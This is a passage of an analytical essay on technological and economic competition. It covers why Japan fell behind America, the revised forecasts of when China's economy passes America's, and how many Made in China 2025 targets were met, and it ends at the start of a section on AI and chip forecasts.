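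Ding attributes the gap in skills to the universities. American universities were free to open new departments, and the number of computer science degrees they awarded more than tripled between 1979 and 1989. Japan's education ministry kept tight control over universities, and in 1997 and 2007 Japan's main computing society based its model courses on American ones that were six years old. Extra government money went to separate research centres, while the budget for university facilities was no higher in 1992 than in 1975. One of these centres, ICOT, gave about 100 engineers excellent training at a time when American universities were producing tens of thousands of computer science graduates a year.

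Many Americans at the time thought Japan had the advantage in skills because it trained more engineers. President Reagan repeated the claim in two State of the Union addresses. But the figures for engineers left out programmers and systems analysts, whose number in America roughly doubled between 1970 and 1982.

The figures on new specialists are weaker evidence than they look. America had more than twice as many people as Japan, so in 1995 it was adding fewer specialists per person. In 2001 it was adding more per person, but only by about a third. The American figures also include immigrants, who made up much of the difference. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, Ding put more weight on America's openness to foreign talent, which Japan lacked.

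Slow adoption of computers also fits the timing poorly, because Japanese productivity stopped growing in the early 1990s, while computers did not raise American growth much until after 1995. Slow adoption can help explain why the gap kept widening, but the crash and the bad loans better explain how it began. A recession by itself lowers measured productivity, because idle factories still count as capital. Ding accepted in the same interview that fiscal and monetary policy mattered.

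Ding also argues that the Japanese case counts heavily against the leading-sector account, since Japan dominated the new industries and still fell behind, but gives his own theory only limited support, because Japan could have failed for many other reasons. In a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE, he said that his book examines how new technology helped countries become great powers in cases where technology was the main cause, and does not try to explain everything that makes a country a great power.

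Supporters of the leading-sector account answer that the leading sector changed. They say Japan won the industries of the 1980s, but America won the more important software industry of the 1990s through Microsoft and Intel. Ding replies that having the largest producers doesn't guarantee the largest benefits, and that both companies often kept their plans secret, which made it harder for other industries to use their products. Ding's reply is reasonable, but the supporters' answer also exposes a weakness in their own theory, because if they can choose the leading sector after seeing which country won, no case could count against it.

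### Frey's explanation

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey attributes America's lead over Japan mainly to competition. His *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) compares American anxiety about China with the fear of Japan in the 1980s. He traces Japan's strengths to the late nineteenth century, when its government set up a national translation bureau and hired thousands of foreign instructors to bring in Western methods. The same skill at absorbing knowledge helped output per person grow by about 8% a year from 1950 to 1973. The Asian Century Institute's *Technology, Innovation, And The Fate Of Nations* (2026), a review of Frey's book on the subject, groups Japan with the Soviet Union as countries that grew fast while catching up and then stagnated.

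Frey argues that America succeeded because its government enforced general rules of competition instead of choosing winners. IBM, for example, was facing an antitrust suit when it decided in 1969 to sell software separately from its machines, which gave independent software companies a market. A 1956 settlement had already required AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to license its patents, including those on the transistor. In Japan the established electronics companies stayed in charge, and ICOT drew its researchers from them.

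Frey also credits flexible supply chains. An American company could design a computer, buy the screen from Japan and the memory from South Korea, have it assembled in Taiwan, and change suppliers whenever a better one appeared. A Japanese group that made its own parts had more reason to keep using them. American companies therefore benefited from Japan's lead in production by buying what it made.

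Frey and Ding agree on a good deal, including that limits on the power of dominant companies helped computers to spread. But Frey would advise governments to start with competition policy, while Ding would start with colleges. South Korea doesn't fit Frey's argument well, because it overtook Japan in computer use even though a few large conglomerates dominated its economy. Competition seems to explain better why new American companies created the software and internet industries, while skills explain more about how quickly other companies could use what they sold.

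### Objections to Ding's theory

In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews in the journal Asia Policy, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept that earlier writers paid too much attention to leading sectors. They object mostly to what Ding's theory leaves out, and Ding replies to several of their objections.

Daniel Drezner mainly objects that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding answers that researchers can identify them early, for example by counting how many different fields of technology mention them in patents. Drezner still has a point. In his own work on Japan, Ding sets aside lasers and biotechnology because their potential was largely unrealised at the time, which a forecaster in 1985 couldn't have known. Drezner also complains that a process lasting decades is of little use to politicians, and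 that the theory ignores politics even though adopting a technology creates losers as well as winners. Ding suggests that policies to spread technology are hard to pass because their benefits are widely shared, but he mostly leaves political questions to politicians.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions work. If the only evidence of good training is that the technology spread, the theory explains very little. Ding concedes that the book gives no exact recipe, since the institutions have ranged from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees, and suggests that decentralised systems may adapt faster. Wei and Solingen also ask whether a country can adopt technology freely when it depends on foreign platforms and suppliers, and whether the ambition to become a great power might be the cause of technology's spread.

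David Kang has a simpler explanation, that Japan had too few people to catch up. Kang puts Japan's population at a third of America's, and so calculates that Japan needed three times America's output per person to match its economy. Ding corrects the population to about half, but even twice America's output per person was far out of reach. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real because its economy reached 71% of the size of America's. But the strong yen accounted for much of that figure. Kang is therefore right about total economic size, but population can't explain why Japan's productivity stopped catching up, which Ding's theory tries to explain.

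Kang also blames complacency. The number of Japanese students in America fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, and governments repeatedly put off economic reforms. But complacency is hard to separate from the effects of stagnation and a smaller young population. The same culture had also produced the rapid growth of earlier decades.

The historian Victor Seow asks how anyone can tell that a technology has spread successfully. The answer depends on what is measured. According to Katz, in *Japan’s Technological Prowess Should Enable 2.3% Per Capita Growth, Part I*, Japan spends heavily on digital technology, but in 2023 it ranked last of 64 economies for how much companies' sales, profits and productivity improved as a result.

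## When China's economy would pass America's: the forecast date and its revisions

Most forecasts that China's economy will pass America's are about total size at market exchange rates. At the turn of the century, China's economy was about the size of Italy's and 12% as large as America's, according to Goldman Sachs economists writing in VoxEU. By 2026 it was 66% as large as America's. Over that period, predictions of when China would pass America ranged from 2018 to never, and some forecasters moved their date by ten years or more in a single revision.

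### The dates

In 2003 the American bank Goldman Sachs published the first widely read forecast of when China's economy would pass America's. The London consultancy Cebr has published a forecast in most Decembers of recent years, the latest in its *World Economic League Table 2026* (2025), so its revisions are the easiest to follow. The Japan Center for Economic Research (JCER) in Tokyo revised its forecast every year from 2020 to 2022. The Lowy Institute in Australia and the London firm Capital Economics were more sceptical from the start. The currency news site FXStreet (2024) carried another forecast, which moved from 2032 to 2042.

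The table's last column shows how fast China would have to gain on America from 2026 for each forecast to come true. That rate combines faster growth and a real rise in the yuan. The starting point is the IMF's October 2026 estimate of the two economies, $32.64 trillion for America and $21.55 trillion for China, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

| Published | Forecaster | Crossing date | Gain needed each year from 2026 |
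|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | About 2040 | 3 points |
| 2009 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 | 42 points |
| 2011 | The Economist | 2018 | Already wrong |
| 2019 | Cebr | 2033 | 5.9 points |
| 2020 | Cebr | 2028 | 21 points |
| 2020 | JCER | 2028 or 2029 | 14 to 21 points |
| 2021 | Capital Economics | Probably never | |
| 2021 | JCER | 2033 | 5.9 points |
| 2022 | Lowy Institute | China passes America but never leads by much | |
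| 2022 | JCER | Not for several decades | |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | About 2035 | 4.6 points |
| 2022 | Cebr | 2036 | 4.2 points |
| 2024 | FXStreet | 2042 | 2.6 points |
| 2024 | Cebr | 2057 | 1.3 points |
| 2025 | Cebr | 2045 | 2.2 points |

China gained about 8 points a year from 2010 to 2015, an exceptionally good period for it. Even at that pace it would need another five years to pass America, so forecasts of a date before 2031, including most of those made between 2009 and 2020, have in effect already failed. Goldman's original forecast of about 2040 may turn out better than most of the later ones, although the bank made it when China's economy was still smaller than Germany's.

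### Growth and the exchange rate

Cebr reports each country's GDP in dollars and also how fast its output grew after inflation. Comparing the two separates the effect of China's faster growth from the effect of prices and the exchange rate:

| Period | China's GDP as a share of America's | Effect of faster growth | Effect of prices and the yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | From 41% to 62% | +30% | +16% |
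| 2015–2020 | From 62% to 71% | +23% | −7% |
| 2020–2025 | From 71% to 64% | +10% | −18% |
| 2025–2040 (forecast) | From 64% to 91% | +33% | +7% |

China's output grew by about 30% between 2020 and 2025 and America's by about 18%, yet in dollar terms China's economy became smaller relative to America's. At 2020 prices and exchange rates, it would have reached 78% of America's size. But American prices rose quickly after the pandemic, and the dollar strengthened as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Chinese prices hardly rose, which Cebr attributes to factories producing more than customers wanted and to weak household spending.

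China's GDP peaked relative to America's within those five years. Goldman's economists put the ratio close to 80% in 2022, higher than Japan's peak of 71% in 1995, even though Chinese prices were well below America's. China's share of the world economy fell from a record 18.5% in 2021 to 16.6% in 2025, according to StatisticsTimes (2026).

### Why forecasters changed their minds

Cebr's date of 2033 came from its last forecast before the pandemic. A year later it moved the date to 2028, because China had contained the virus and kept growing in 2020 while the American economy shrank. It expected China to grow by 5.7% a year from 2021 to 2025, and America by 1.9% a year from 2022 to 2024.

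Cebr's growth forecast for China was nearly right, since growth averaged about 5.4% on official figures. America grew by more than 2.5% a year, faster than Cebr expected. The larger mistake was about the currency. Cebr's growth rates alone would not have closed the gap by 2028, so the date also relied on a real rise in the yuan, which instead fell by nearly a fifth.

Cebr then moved the date to 2030 and, in December 2022, to 2036. By then the pandemic had become a reason for a later date, because China was still locking down whole cities and its economy grew by only 3% that year. Cebr also expected trade disputes with the West to slow China's growth.

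The next worry was China's property developers, which had borrowed too much and which Cebr's *The Chinese economy* (2023) described as bankrupt in practice. It compared two estimates of how much of the economy depended on property. The better-known one, by Kenneth Rogoff and a co-author, was 30% of GDP, against 20% in Britain and France. Researchers at the Spanish bank CaixaBank put it at 24%, compared with the 16 or 17% that China might need once it was fully developed. China therefore had to find other uses for 7 to 10% of its economy. If that took ten years and nothing replaced the lost building work, growth would be up to a percentage point lower each year.

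Cebr still expected China's economy to pass America's in the 2030s. By December 2024 it had moved its forecast to 2057, because America had kept growing strongly and Chinese households were still spending little.

Cebr's latest revision went the other way, bringing the date forward to 2045. Cebr attributed the change mainly to "downward revisions to the United States' long-term outlook" and saw no material improvement in China's economy. It expects China to grow by 4.1% a year until 2030 and 3.8% a year in the 2030s, while its figures for America imply growth of about 1.9% a year. Its worries about America include government debt of 125% of GDP, a large deficit and the risk of a fall in financial markets.

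A change of less than a percentage point in expected annual growth moved the date by twelve years, and it could easily reverse. Starting from the 2025 figures, China has to gain on America by 1.4 points a year to pass it in 2057 and by 2.3 points to pass it in 2045. In October 2026 the IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, helped by investment in technology, according to *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%*, a report by Geng and Liu (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. If that growth continued, Cebr's date would move back to about 2049.

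Goldman had other reasons for its revision. In the years after its 2011 projections, China grew slightly faster than the bank had expected, but America also grew faster than forecast and the dollar rose sharply. Goldman's new date of around 2035 allowed for slower growth as China's population aged. Ji's *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected* also stressed this point. Goldman's economists thought the dollar was overvalued and more likely to fall than rise over the following ten years. That was reasonable, but China's economy has since fallen further behind America's in dollar terms. To overtake by around 2035, it would now have to gain on America about twice as fast as recent growth rates imply.

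JCER's first date, like Cebr's, reflected the pandemic. By the end of 2022 JCER no longer expected China's economy to pass America's in the coming decades, citing China's lockdowns, American restrictions on chip exports and China's shrinking workforce. The forecast in FXStreet delayed the date by ten years, partly because China's recovery after the lockdowns was short and partly because the yuan was weaker than expected.

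These forecasters read the same news at about the same time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At the end of 2020, several of them gave dates around 2028, but they were mostly extrapolating from one unusual year.

### What one or two points of growth can do

The formula for crossing dates shows why the forecasts move so much. The natural logarithm of 32.64 divided by 21.55 is 0.415. Dividing that by the speed at which China gains on America gives the number of years from 2026:

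| China's yearly gain on America | Years to crossing | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10 | 2036 |
| 2.5 points | 17 | 2043 |
| 1 point | 42 | 2068 |

Cutting China's annual gain on America from 4 percentage points to 2.5 delays the date its economy becomes larger by about six years. Cutting the gain further, to 1 point, adds another 25 years. At that level, a change of a tenth of a point moves the date by about four years, and nobody can forecast two countries' growth over several decades that precisely.

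The IMF expected China to grow by 4.5% in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). With American growth at 2.3%, China gains 2.2 percentage points a year on America and would pass it in 2045, the same date as Cebr's. This calculation leaves out changes in the exchange rate, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) likewise assumes that real exchange rates stay at their August 2026 level. A lasting one-time rise of 10% in the yuan would bring the crossing forward by about four years if China were gaining 2.5 points a year, and by almost ten years if it were gaining 1 point.

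China's growth figures are also in dispute. Rhodium Group estimated that China's economy grew by only 2.4 to 2.8% in 2024, against the official 5%. America's grew by 2.8% that year, so if Rhodium is right, China was not gaining on America through growth.

In 2019 Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, bet the historian Niall Ferguson that China's economy would become larger than America's within twenty years. The bet has to be judged at market exchange rates, because China was already ahead at PPP. For Lin to win by 2039, China's economy, measured in dollars, must grow 3.2 percentage points a year faster than America's from 2026. It grew 2.7 points a year faster from 2015 to 2020 but about 2 points a year slower over the next five years, so Ferguson is probably the favourite. But if the yuan rose by 20% in real terms, China would need to outgrow America by only 1.8 points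 a year apart from the currency's rise, which is less than the gap in official growth rates. The exchange rate could therefore decide the bet, as it decided when Japan's income per person passed America's.

### Whether China might never pass America

The calculations above assume that China gains on America at a constant rate, but very fast growth tends to fall back towards the world average. If China stops growing faster than America before its economy has caught up, it can catch up only if the yuan strengthens.

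Suppose China's gain on America starts at 2.2 points a year and shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. China passes America only if the gain lasts until about 2064. If the gain runs out in 2050, China's economy reaches only about 86% of the size of America's. A forecaster who says "2045" and one who says "never" may therefore agree about growth in the next few years and disagree only about how quickly China's gain will shrink.

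In 2022 the Lowy Institute expected Chinese growth to slow to about 3% by 2030 and 2% by 2040, because the workforce was shrinking, new buildings and factories were adding less to output, and productivity was rising more slowly. On those assumptions China would become the largest economy but never have a meaningful lead. Capital Economics expected growth to fall to about 2% by 2030, in which case China would never overtake America. That forecast looks too low so far against official growth of around 4.5% in 2026, but it is much closer to Rhodium's figures.

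Cebr (2023) also doubted that any country would dominate. It expected the economies of China, India and America to be roughly equal in size for most of the second half of the century, so small exchange-rate movements could change which country came first from one year to the next.

### The crossing that has already happened

At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's economy passed America's in the 2010s. In April 2014 an international survey of prices found that money went further in China than statisticians had assumed. The new figures could put China first by the end of that year, about five years earlier than the IMF had predicted, according to ChinaFile's *Will China’s Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014). Much of this revision came from better price data rather than higher output.

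ChinaFile's *Does Size Matter?* (2015) reports that China's chief statistician, Ma Jiantang, denied in January 2015 that China had overtaken America. China had some reason to play down its size, because it was asking to be treated as a developing country in trade and climate negotiations. Cebr noticed in 2023 that Chinese officials still avoided talking about when their economy would pass America's.

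China's lead at PPP has since grown. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* puts China's economy at $41.2 trillion and America's at $30.8 trillion, a lead of 34%, and argues that PPP is generally the better guide to economic power. But market exchange rates better measure what a country can buy from others, so China can have more resources for production at home while America still has more to spend on foreign chips, companies and scientists.

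Neither total measures how much a country has left after meeting its people's basic needs. Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, some six times as much as Britain, but Britain easily defeated it in the First Opium War twenty years later. Most of China's output went to feeding its very large population. China is far richer now than it was then, but by Cebr's figures its output per person is still only about a third of America's, even at PPP. A country with higher output per person can usually spare a larger share of its output for long wars or large research programmes.

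Even if China and America grew at the same speed, a 51% real rise in the yuan would make their economies equal at market rates. Prices in China are about half those in America, and a poor country's prices usually rise towards rich-country levels as it develops, so forecasters had good reason to expect some of that rise. But the yuan has lost value in real terms since 2015.

### Forecasts of collapse

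Other forecasters were wrong in the opposite direction. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the American lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five years, perhaps ten. State banks had lent heavily to state companies that couldn't repay, and Chang thought that joining the World Trade Organization would expose the banks and the companies to competition they couldn't survive.

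Chang was right about the bad loans. But the government owned the banks, so it could move the loans elsewhere and put new money into them before depositors panicked. Joining the World Trade Organisation helped Chinese exporters far more than it hurt state companies. China's economy grew by about 10% a year over the next decade and passed Japan's in 2010. At the end of 2011 Chang admitted that his predicted date had been wrong and moved it to 2012.

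Better economists made milder versions of the same mistake. Krugman, who had been right about the Soviet Union and largely right about Japan, wrote in 2013 that China's growth model had reached its limit and that the only question was how bad the crash would be. Growth slowed, but it was still about 6% in 2019. Pettis, who had correctly bet against The Economist's date, expected growth of no more than 3 or 4% a year in the decade after 2012, but official growth averaged about 6%. He argues that the official figure counts much wasted investment as output. He may well be right, but the forecast as he made it was still wrong.

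Krugman and Pettis were right that China invested too much and its households spent too little. Cebr gives weak household demand as a reason for its own later dates. But Krugman and Pettis misjudged how long a government that controls the banks can keep an economy growing after such problems appear. When the property market turned down in 2021, developers went bankrupt and prices stagnated, but the banks stayed open and exports kept rising.

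## Made in China 2025: which industrial targets China met

In May 2015 China's State Council issued *Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year plan that set dated targets for manufacturing. Most of those dates have now passed. China was already the world's largest manufacturer, but its leaders thought its industry was "large but not strong". The plan aimed to raise Chinese manufacturers' share of world markets and reduce China's dependence on foreign goods. It called for China to make 70% of the core components and key materials it used by 2025, and to lead the world in manufacturing by 2049.

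The plan named ten sectors, and a roadmap on the website of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2015) added more than 250 specific targets that autumn. The government said the roadmap wasn't binding, although a vice premier endorsed it. After America put tariffs on the targeted industries in 2018, Chinese officials stopped using the plan's name but kept its policies.

These targets differ from ordinary forecasts because the government that set them could spend money to meet them. But many have a measure, a threshold and a date, so they can be checked like forecasts. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, scored 40 of them for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The table gives one target from each sector.

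| Sector | Target | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Half of the chips China uses to be Chinese by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 | Missed |
| Machine tools and robots | Chinese firms to sell 70% of China's industrial robots by 2025 | 52% in 2024, up from 18% in 2015 | Missed |
| Aircraft and space | Chinese airliners to have 10% of the home market by 2025 | 7% in 2024 | Missed |
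| Ships | Half of the world market for high-tech vessels by 2025 | 48% of orders for petroleum gas carriers, 38% for natural gas carriers | Mixed |
| Railways | 40% of sales to be abroad by 2025 | 16% | Missed |
| Electric and fuel-saving vehicles | 3 million Chinese electric vehicles a year | 3.5 million in 2021 | Met |
| Electrical equipment | Over 80% of the home market for new-energy equipment by 2025 | Over 95% in wind turbines by 2015 | Met |
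| Farm machinery | 95% of the home market by 2025 | 90% in 2023 | Mixed |
| New materials | 85% of the home market for strategic materials | No reliable total | Unclear |
| Drugs and medical devices | 5 to 10 new drugs approved abroad by 2025 | 7 approved in America | Met |

### How many targets China met

China met 14 of the 40 targets, missed 19, and had mixed results on five. The other two were too vague to judge. China missed all seven of its aviation targets. Some misses were small, such as the space station that China finished in 2022 instead of 2020. Blaugher and colleagues still conclude that China broadly succeeded in about half the sectors and made large gains in most of the others.

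Other assessments gave higher scores. In 2024 the South China Morning Post found that China had met 86% of about 260 targets, including 75% in new materials, the weakest sector. Its list included narrow technical goals, such as making cheap titanium alloy powder, which a country can meet without selling much of the product. The Chinese business school CKGSB also judged, in *Made in China 2025* (2025), that China had met most of its goals. *The World China Made* (Rubio, 2024) assessed the strength of Chinese industry instead of the targets and found leadership or substantial progress in every sector except farm machinery. But the European Union's chamber of commerce in China thought the country had become a technological leader in only three of the ten sectors.

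Much of the disagreement is about what makes a product Chinese. A scanner that a German company builds in Shanghai is made in China, but not by a Chinese company. Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025), in *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a Rhodium Group report, treat the two separately, and their verdicts add up as follows:

| Kind of target | Fully met | Partly met | Missed | Not judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
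| Share of China's market made in China, by any company | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Share of China's market held by Chinese companies | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of the world market held by Chinese companies | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

China was better at getting goods made within its borders than at replacing the foreign companies that made them. In 2022, for example, foreign companies sold about 80% of the CT scanners in China, but imports met only about 40% of demand, because the government had pressed those companies to build scanners locally. The good results in the bottom row are less impressive than they look, because they cover only telecoms equipment, ships and aircraft, and China was already strong in the first two when the plan began.

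Counting hits and misses also gives too much credit for easy targets. Chinese companies already had over 95% of the home market for wind turbines in 2015, so meeting the 80% target doesn't show that the plan worked. In robots, they nearly tripled their share but still missed the target. China missed its railway target partly because its train makers were busy at home, where the high-speed network more than doubled between 2015 and 2023. The Chinese company DJI has almost 70% of the world drone market, but the roadmap set only vague goals for drones.

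China now does well at using industrial robots as well as producing them, which is some evidence against Ding's argument that it is slow to adopt technology. By 2023 it had 470 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, more than twice as many as in 2019 and the third-highest rate in the world. The rate is per worker, so the size of China's workforce can't explain it.

The American assessments may be biased toward stressing how much China has achieved. The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members compete with Chinese companies, commissioned the Rhodium report, and the congressional commission studies threats to American security. This possible bias makes the number of missed targets they report more convincing.

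### Electric cars and batteries

China's government began promoting electric cars as early as 2007. American, German and Japanese companies were far ahead in petrol engines, which electric cars don't need. Officials hoped Chinese companies could start level with everyone else.

The government supported both makers and buyers of electric cars. Carmakers got grants, cheap loans, and discounted land and electricity. Buyers got rebates, tax exemptions, and faster registration. Cities bought electric buses and taxis before many households wanted electric cars. By the end of 2022, China had 5.2 million charging points.

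Protection mattered most for batteries. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for subsidies only if its battery maker was on an approved list, which left out Samsung, LG and Panasonic. Chinese battery makers therefore had a fast-growing market largely to themselves, and could spread their costs over more batteries as they expanded. They also took control of more of the supply chain, including lithium and graphite processing. Local governments worked with Tesla, the American market leader, to find and develop Chinese suppliers for its cars.

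Many Chinese carmakers then competed for the same buyers, which forced them to cut prices and bring out new models quickly. BYD, the most successful, sold 69,222 electric and hybrid vehicles in 2015 and 4.27 million in 2024. The roadmap's target was 3 million from the whole country in 2025. In 2024 Chinese brands sold about 10.5 million, or 62% of the world total.

Most of those sales were in China, where Blaugher and colleagues estimate that Chinese brands had about 91% of the market that year. Abroad, Chinese brands sold about 562,000 of the six million electric cars bought, or 9%. Boullenois and colleagues put that share at 17%, perhaps because they count Volvo, which is Chinese-owned. On either figure, foreign brands still led outside China, but Chinese brands' share of the European Union's electric car market rose from under 1% in 2019 to 8% in 2023. China leads the world more clearly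 in batteries, where its companies own about 85% of the capacity to make cells.

The government also wanted Chinese companies to succeed in petrol cars, but foreign companies still sold about 60% of the petrol cars in China in the first eight months of 2024. Subsidies had shifted towards electric cars, which explains part of the difference between the two markets. But the government had promoted Chinese petrol cars for decades, with little success against companies with long experience of making engines.

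### Solar panels

Chinese companies were already making 40% of the world's solar cells in 2008, seven years before the plan, although they didn't invent the technology. Government loans helped them build very large factories. Local governments created industrial parks where suppliers worked close to panel makers, and one of them moved existing companies out to make room. Engineers then made many small improvements to the production process, which lowered costs further. By 2023 China had at least 80% of the world market at every stage of production.

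Solar panels suited this approach because buyers care mostly about price, as buyers of memory chips did in the 1980s, and can easily switch makers. A company with lower costs can win customers abroad without a famous brand or a network of repair shops. China also installed panels quickly at home, and in July 2024 it reached its goal of 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power, six years early.

| Measure | China's share of the world total |
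|---|---|
| Electric car sales (cars sold in China) | 37% in 2020, 58% in 2023, 65% in 2024 |
| Solar manufacturing | 40% of cells in 2008, 47% in 2015, over 80% in 2023 |
| Ships delivered, by tonnage | 5% in 1999, 36% in 2015, 53% in 2024 |
| Exports of power equipment | 28% in 2015, 40% in 2023 |
| Car exports | 3% in 2015, 9% in 2023 |
| All manufacturing | 5% in 2001, 26% in 2015, 29% in 2023 |

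The bottom row shows that China made most of its gains in share of world manufacturing before the plan. Its output kept growing afterwards and by 2024 was nearly 60% larger than America's, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026). But the plan did more to change what China made than to raise its share of world manufacturing.

### Commercial aircraft

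Airliners should have been an easier target in one respect, because state-owned airlines dominate Chinese aviation and the government could all but guarantee customers. In 2015 the state-owned manufacturer COMAC presented the C919, a jet about the size of the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320. The company promised a first flight in 2016 and a first delivery in 2019. The plane first flew in 2017, reached its first airline in December 2022, and began carrying passengers in 2023.

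COMAC delivered 13 C919 airliners in 2024. It had reported 1,061 orders, which would take about 80 years to fill at that rate. COMAC will no doubt speed up, but the 2024 interim report of Air China, one of its customers, listed only 10 C919s among the 40 aircraft the airline expected to add in 2025, and another 10 among 76 in 2026.

COMAC also depended heavily on foreign parts. A 2020 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which Boullenois and colleagues cite, found that almost three-fifths of the C919's main suppliers were American and a third were European. Only 14 were in China, and half of those were joint ventures with foreign companies. The mix of suppliers had changed little by 2024. China's own engine for the plane, the CJ-1000A, was supposed to be in commercial use by 2025 but was still in trials that year and had not flown on a C919.

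The methods that worked for trains and electric cars worked badly for commercial aircraft. Foreign train makers handed over their designs in the 2000s because China was building more high-speed railways than anyone else and required them to share technology if they wanted to take part. Only three companies make commercial jet engines, and they could sell to China without giving away their most valuable knowledge. An aircraft manufacturer also can't sell early versions cheaply and improve them as customers complain, because it must first satisfy regulators that a plane is safe. Europe's regulator doesn't expect to certify the C919 before 2028. The plane also uses more fuel than its rivals and has a shorter range, so foreign airlines have little reason to wait for it.

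COMAC has done better with a smaller jet, the C909. By 2025, 149 were in service, including a few with airlines in Laos and Vietnam. Like the C909, the C919 may sell mainly because Chinese airlines have to buy it.

Boullenois and colleagues find that Chinese companies gained most where success required a lot of capital, where the home market was large, or where no foreign company had yet taken the lead. Aircraft manufacturing meets the first two conditions but not the third. Shipbuilding also had strong leaders, in South Korea and Japan, but China overtook them with the help of $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013. Established rivals therefore seem a serious obstacle mainly when they also have knowledge that is hard to copy.

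### What Western observers expected

Some Westerners badly underestimated Chinese industry. In 2011 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, laughed when a television interviewer mentioned BYD as a competitor, but in April 2025 BYD sold more fully electric cars in Europe than Tesla did. In a 2014 Harvard Business Review article, *Why China Can't Innovate*, Regina Abrami, William Kirby and Warren McFarlan argued that the political system would hold China's inventors back.

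Critics also doubted the plan itself. When Beijing was considering delaying some targets, the Macau Daily Times published an analysis titled *China's made in 2025 ambitions are a paper tiger* (2018). Electric and hybrid cars have since reached half of new car sales in China, although critics had expected the 2018 tariffs to limit the country's technological ambitions, according to IMD, a Swiss business school.

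Few of these predictions had a threshold or a date, so forecasters can't properly score most of them. The roadmap's target of 3 million electric vehicles had both. The Chinese experts who wrote it underestimated their country's greatest industrial success of the decade by a factor of more than three.

Sceptics were right about some of the targets. In 2019 the analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey wrote that the chip targets rested on "highly questionable assumptions", and China missed them by a wide margin. It also missed the aircraft targets. Other Westerners took the plan seriously, including the American officials who put tariffs on goods from the industries it promoted. The mistake was to expect Chinese innovation to succeed or fail as a whole, when results varied so much between industries.

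Foreign companies are now less dismissive of their Chinese competitors. In Rhodium's survey of American companies in China, 62% expected their Chinese competitors to match them technologically within five to ten years, or between about 2030 and 2035. In chips, half expected it to take longer than ten years. These forecasts include dates, but companies that want protection from their rivals have some reason to exaggerate the threat.

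### Why research papers are a different measure

ASPI's tracker, which counts each country's most-cited papers, shows a much larger Chinese lead than the industrial targets do. Coughter reports that America led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–2007, but China led in 57 of them in 2019–2023. ASPI later expanded the list to 74. China led in 66 of those in 2020–2024 and in 69 in the latest count, published in March 2026.

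A country can publish excellent research on a technology without being able to make it. China published more than 30% of the most-cited papers on advanced aircraft engines in 2023, but it still had no commercial engine of its own for its airliner. Iran ranks ahead of the United States in papers on smart materials and biofuels, but it is not widely considered an industrial leader in either. Japan, by contrast, ranks among the top five countries in research on only three technologies, down from ten a decade ago, yet its companies still supply materials that the world's chipmakers depend on heavily.

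Much of what manufacturers know never appears in a paper, because companies keep it secret or their engineers learn it by running a production line. Chinese companies also did only 15% of their country's basic research in 2021, compared with 33% for American companies and 47% for Japanese ones. Universities and state institutes did the rest. They have more reason to publish and are less involved in manufacturing. The tracker is therefore better evidence of who leads in research than of who leads in production, although China leads in both for batteries.

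### Overcapacity, thin profits and tariffs

China spent heavily to get these results. Its industrial policy cost 1.7% of GDP in 2019, more than it spent on defence. In the industries that researchers have studied, state support averaged 4.5% of companies' revenue in China, compared with 0.69% in rich countries.

Much of the money was wasted because local governments competed to have their own car, battery or chip factories, and together they built far more capacity than customers needed. Companies then cut their prices to keep the factories busy. Local governments often gave more support to the weakest companies, which would normally have closed. As a result, most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries lose money. In machine tools, where sales were falling, Chinese companies' profits dropped by 77% in 2024.

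Chinese companies have earned much less than their market shares suggest. In 2022, companies from China and Hong Kong made 16% of the profits of the world's 2,000 largest companies, compared with 38% for American companies. In high-tech industries, the share for China and Hong Kong was only 6%. There is also little sign that the subsidies made industry more efficient. A 2024 study cited by Rhodium found that companies in the targeted sectors spent more on research but had no substantial gains in productivity or profits. Productivity in China's economy as a whole has stagnated for a decade.

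Low prices at home also pushed Chinese companies to sell abroad. In 2023 and 2024 the volume of China's exports grew more than twice as fast as their value, because prices were falling. This helped foreign buyers of solar panels and cars but alarmed foreign manufacturers. In 2024 America raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%. The European Union found that subsidies had distorted competition and added duties of up to 35%. In October 2025 America also began charging Chinese ships to use its ports, but a month later it suspended the fees for one year.

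The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy* (2026) finds that Beijing is "doubling down" on its industrial policy, with state support now reaching every stage of production. This support will likely help China gain more market share, but it also adds to the overcapacity that keeps profits low and leads other countries to close their markets.

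## Artificial intelligence and chips: forecasts since 2017 and the gap in 2026

China missed its 2020 target for chips by a wide margin. The shortfall matters most in artificial intelligence (AI), because training AI models takes very large numbers of advanced chips. Even so, forecasters have been unusually willing to name a year when China will take the lead in AI. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Over the next fifteen months, two former Google executives, Eric Schmidt and Kai-Fu Lee, described futures that journalists turned into predictions with specific dates.

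### What the forecasters said

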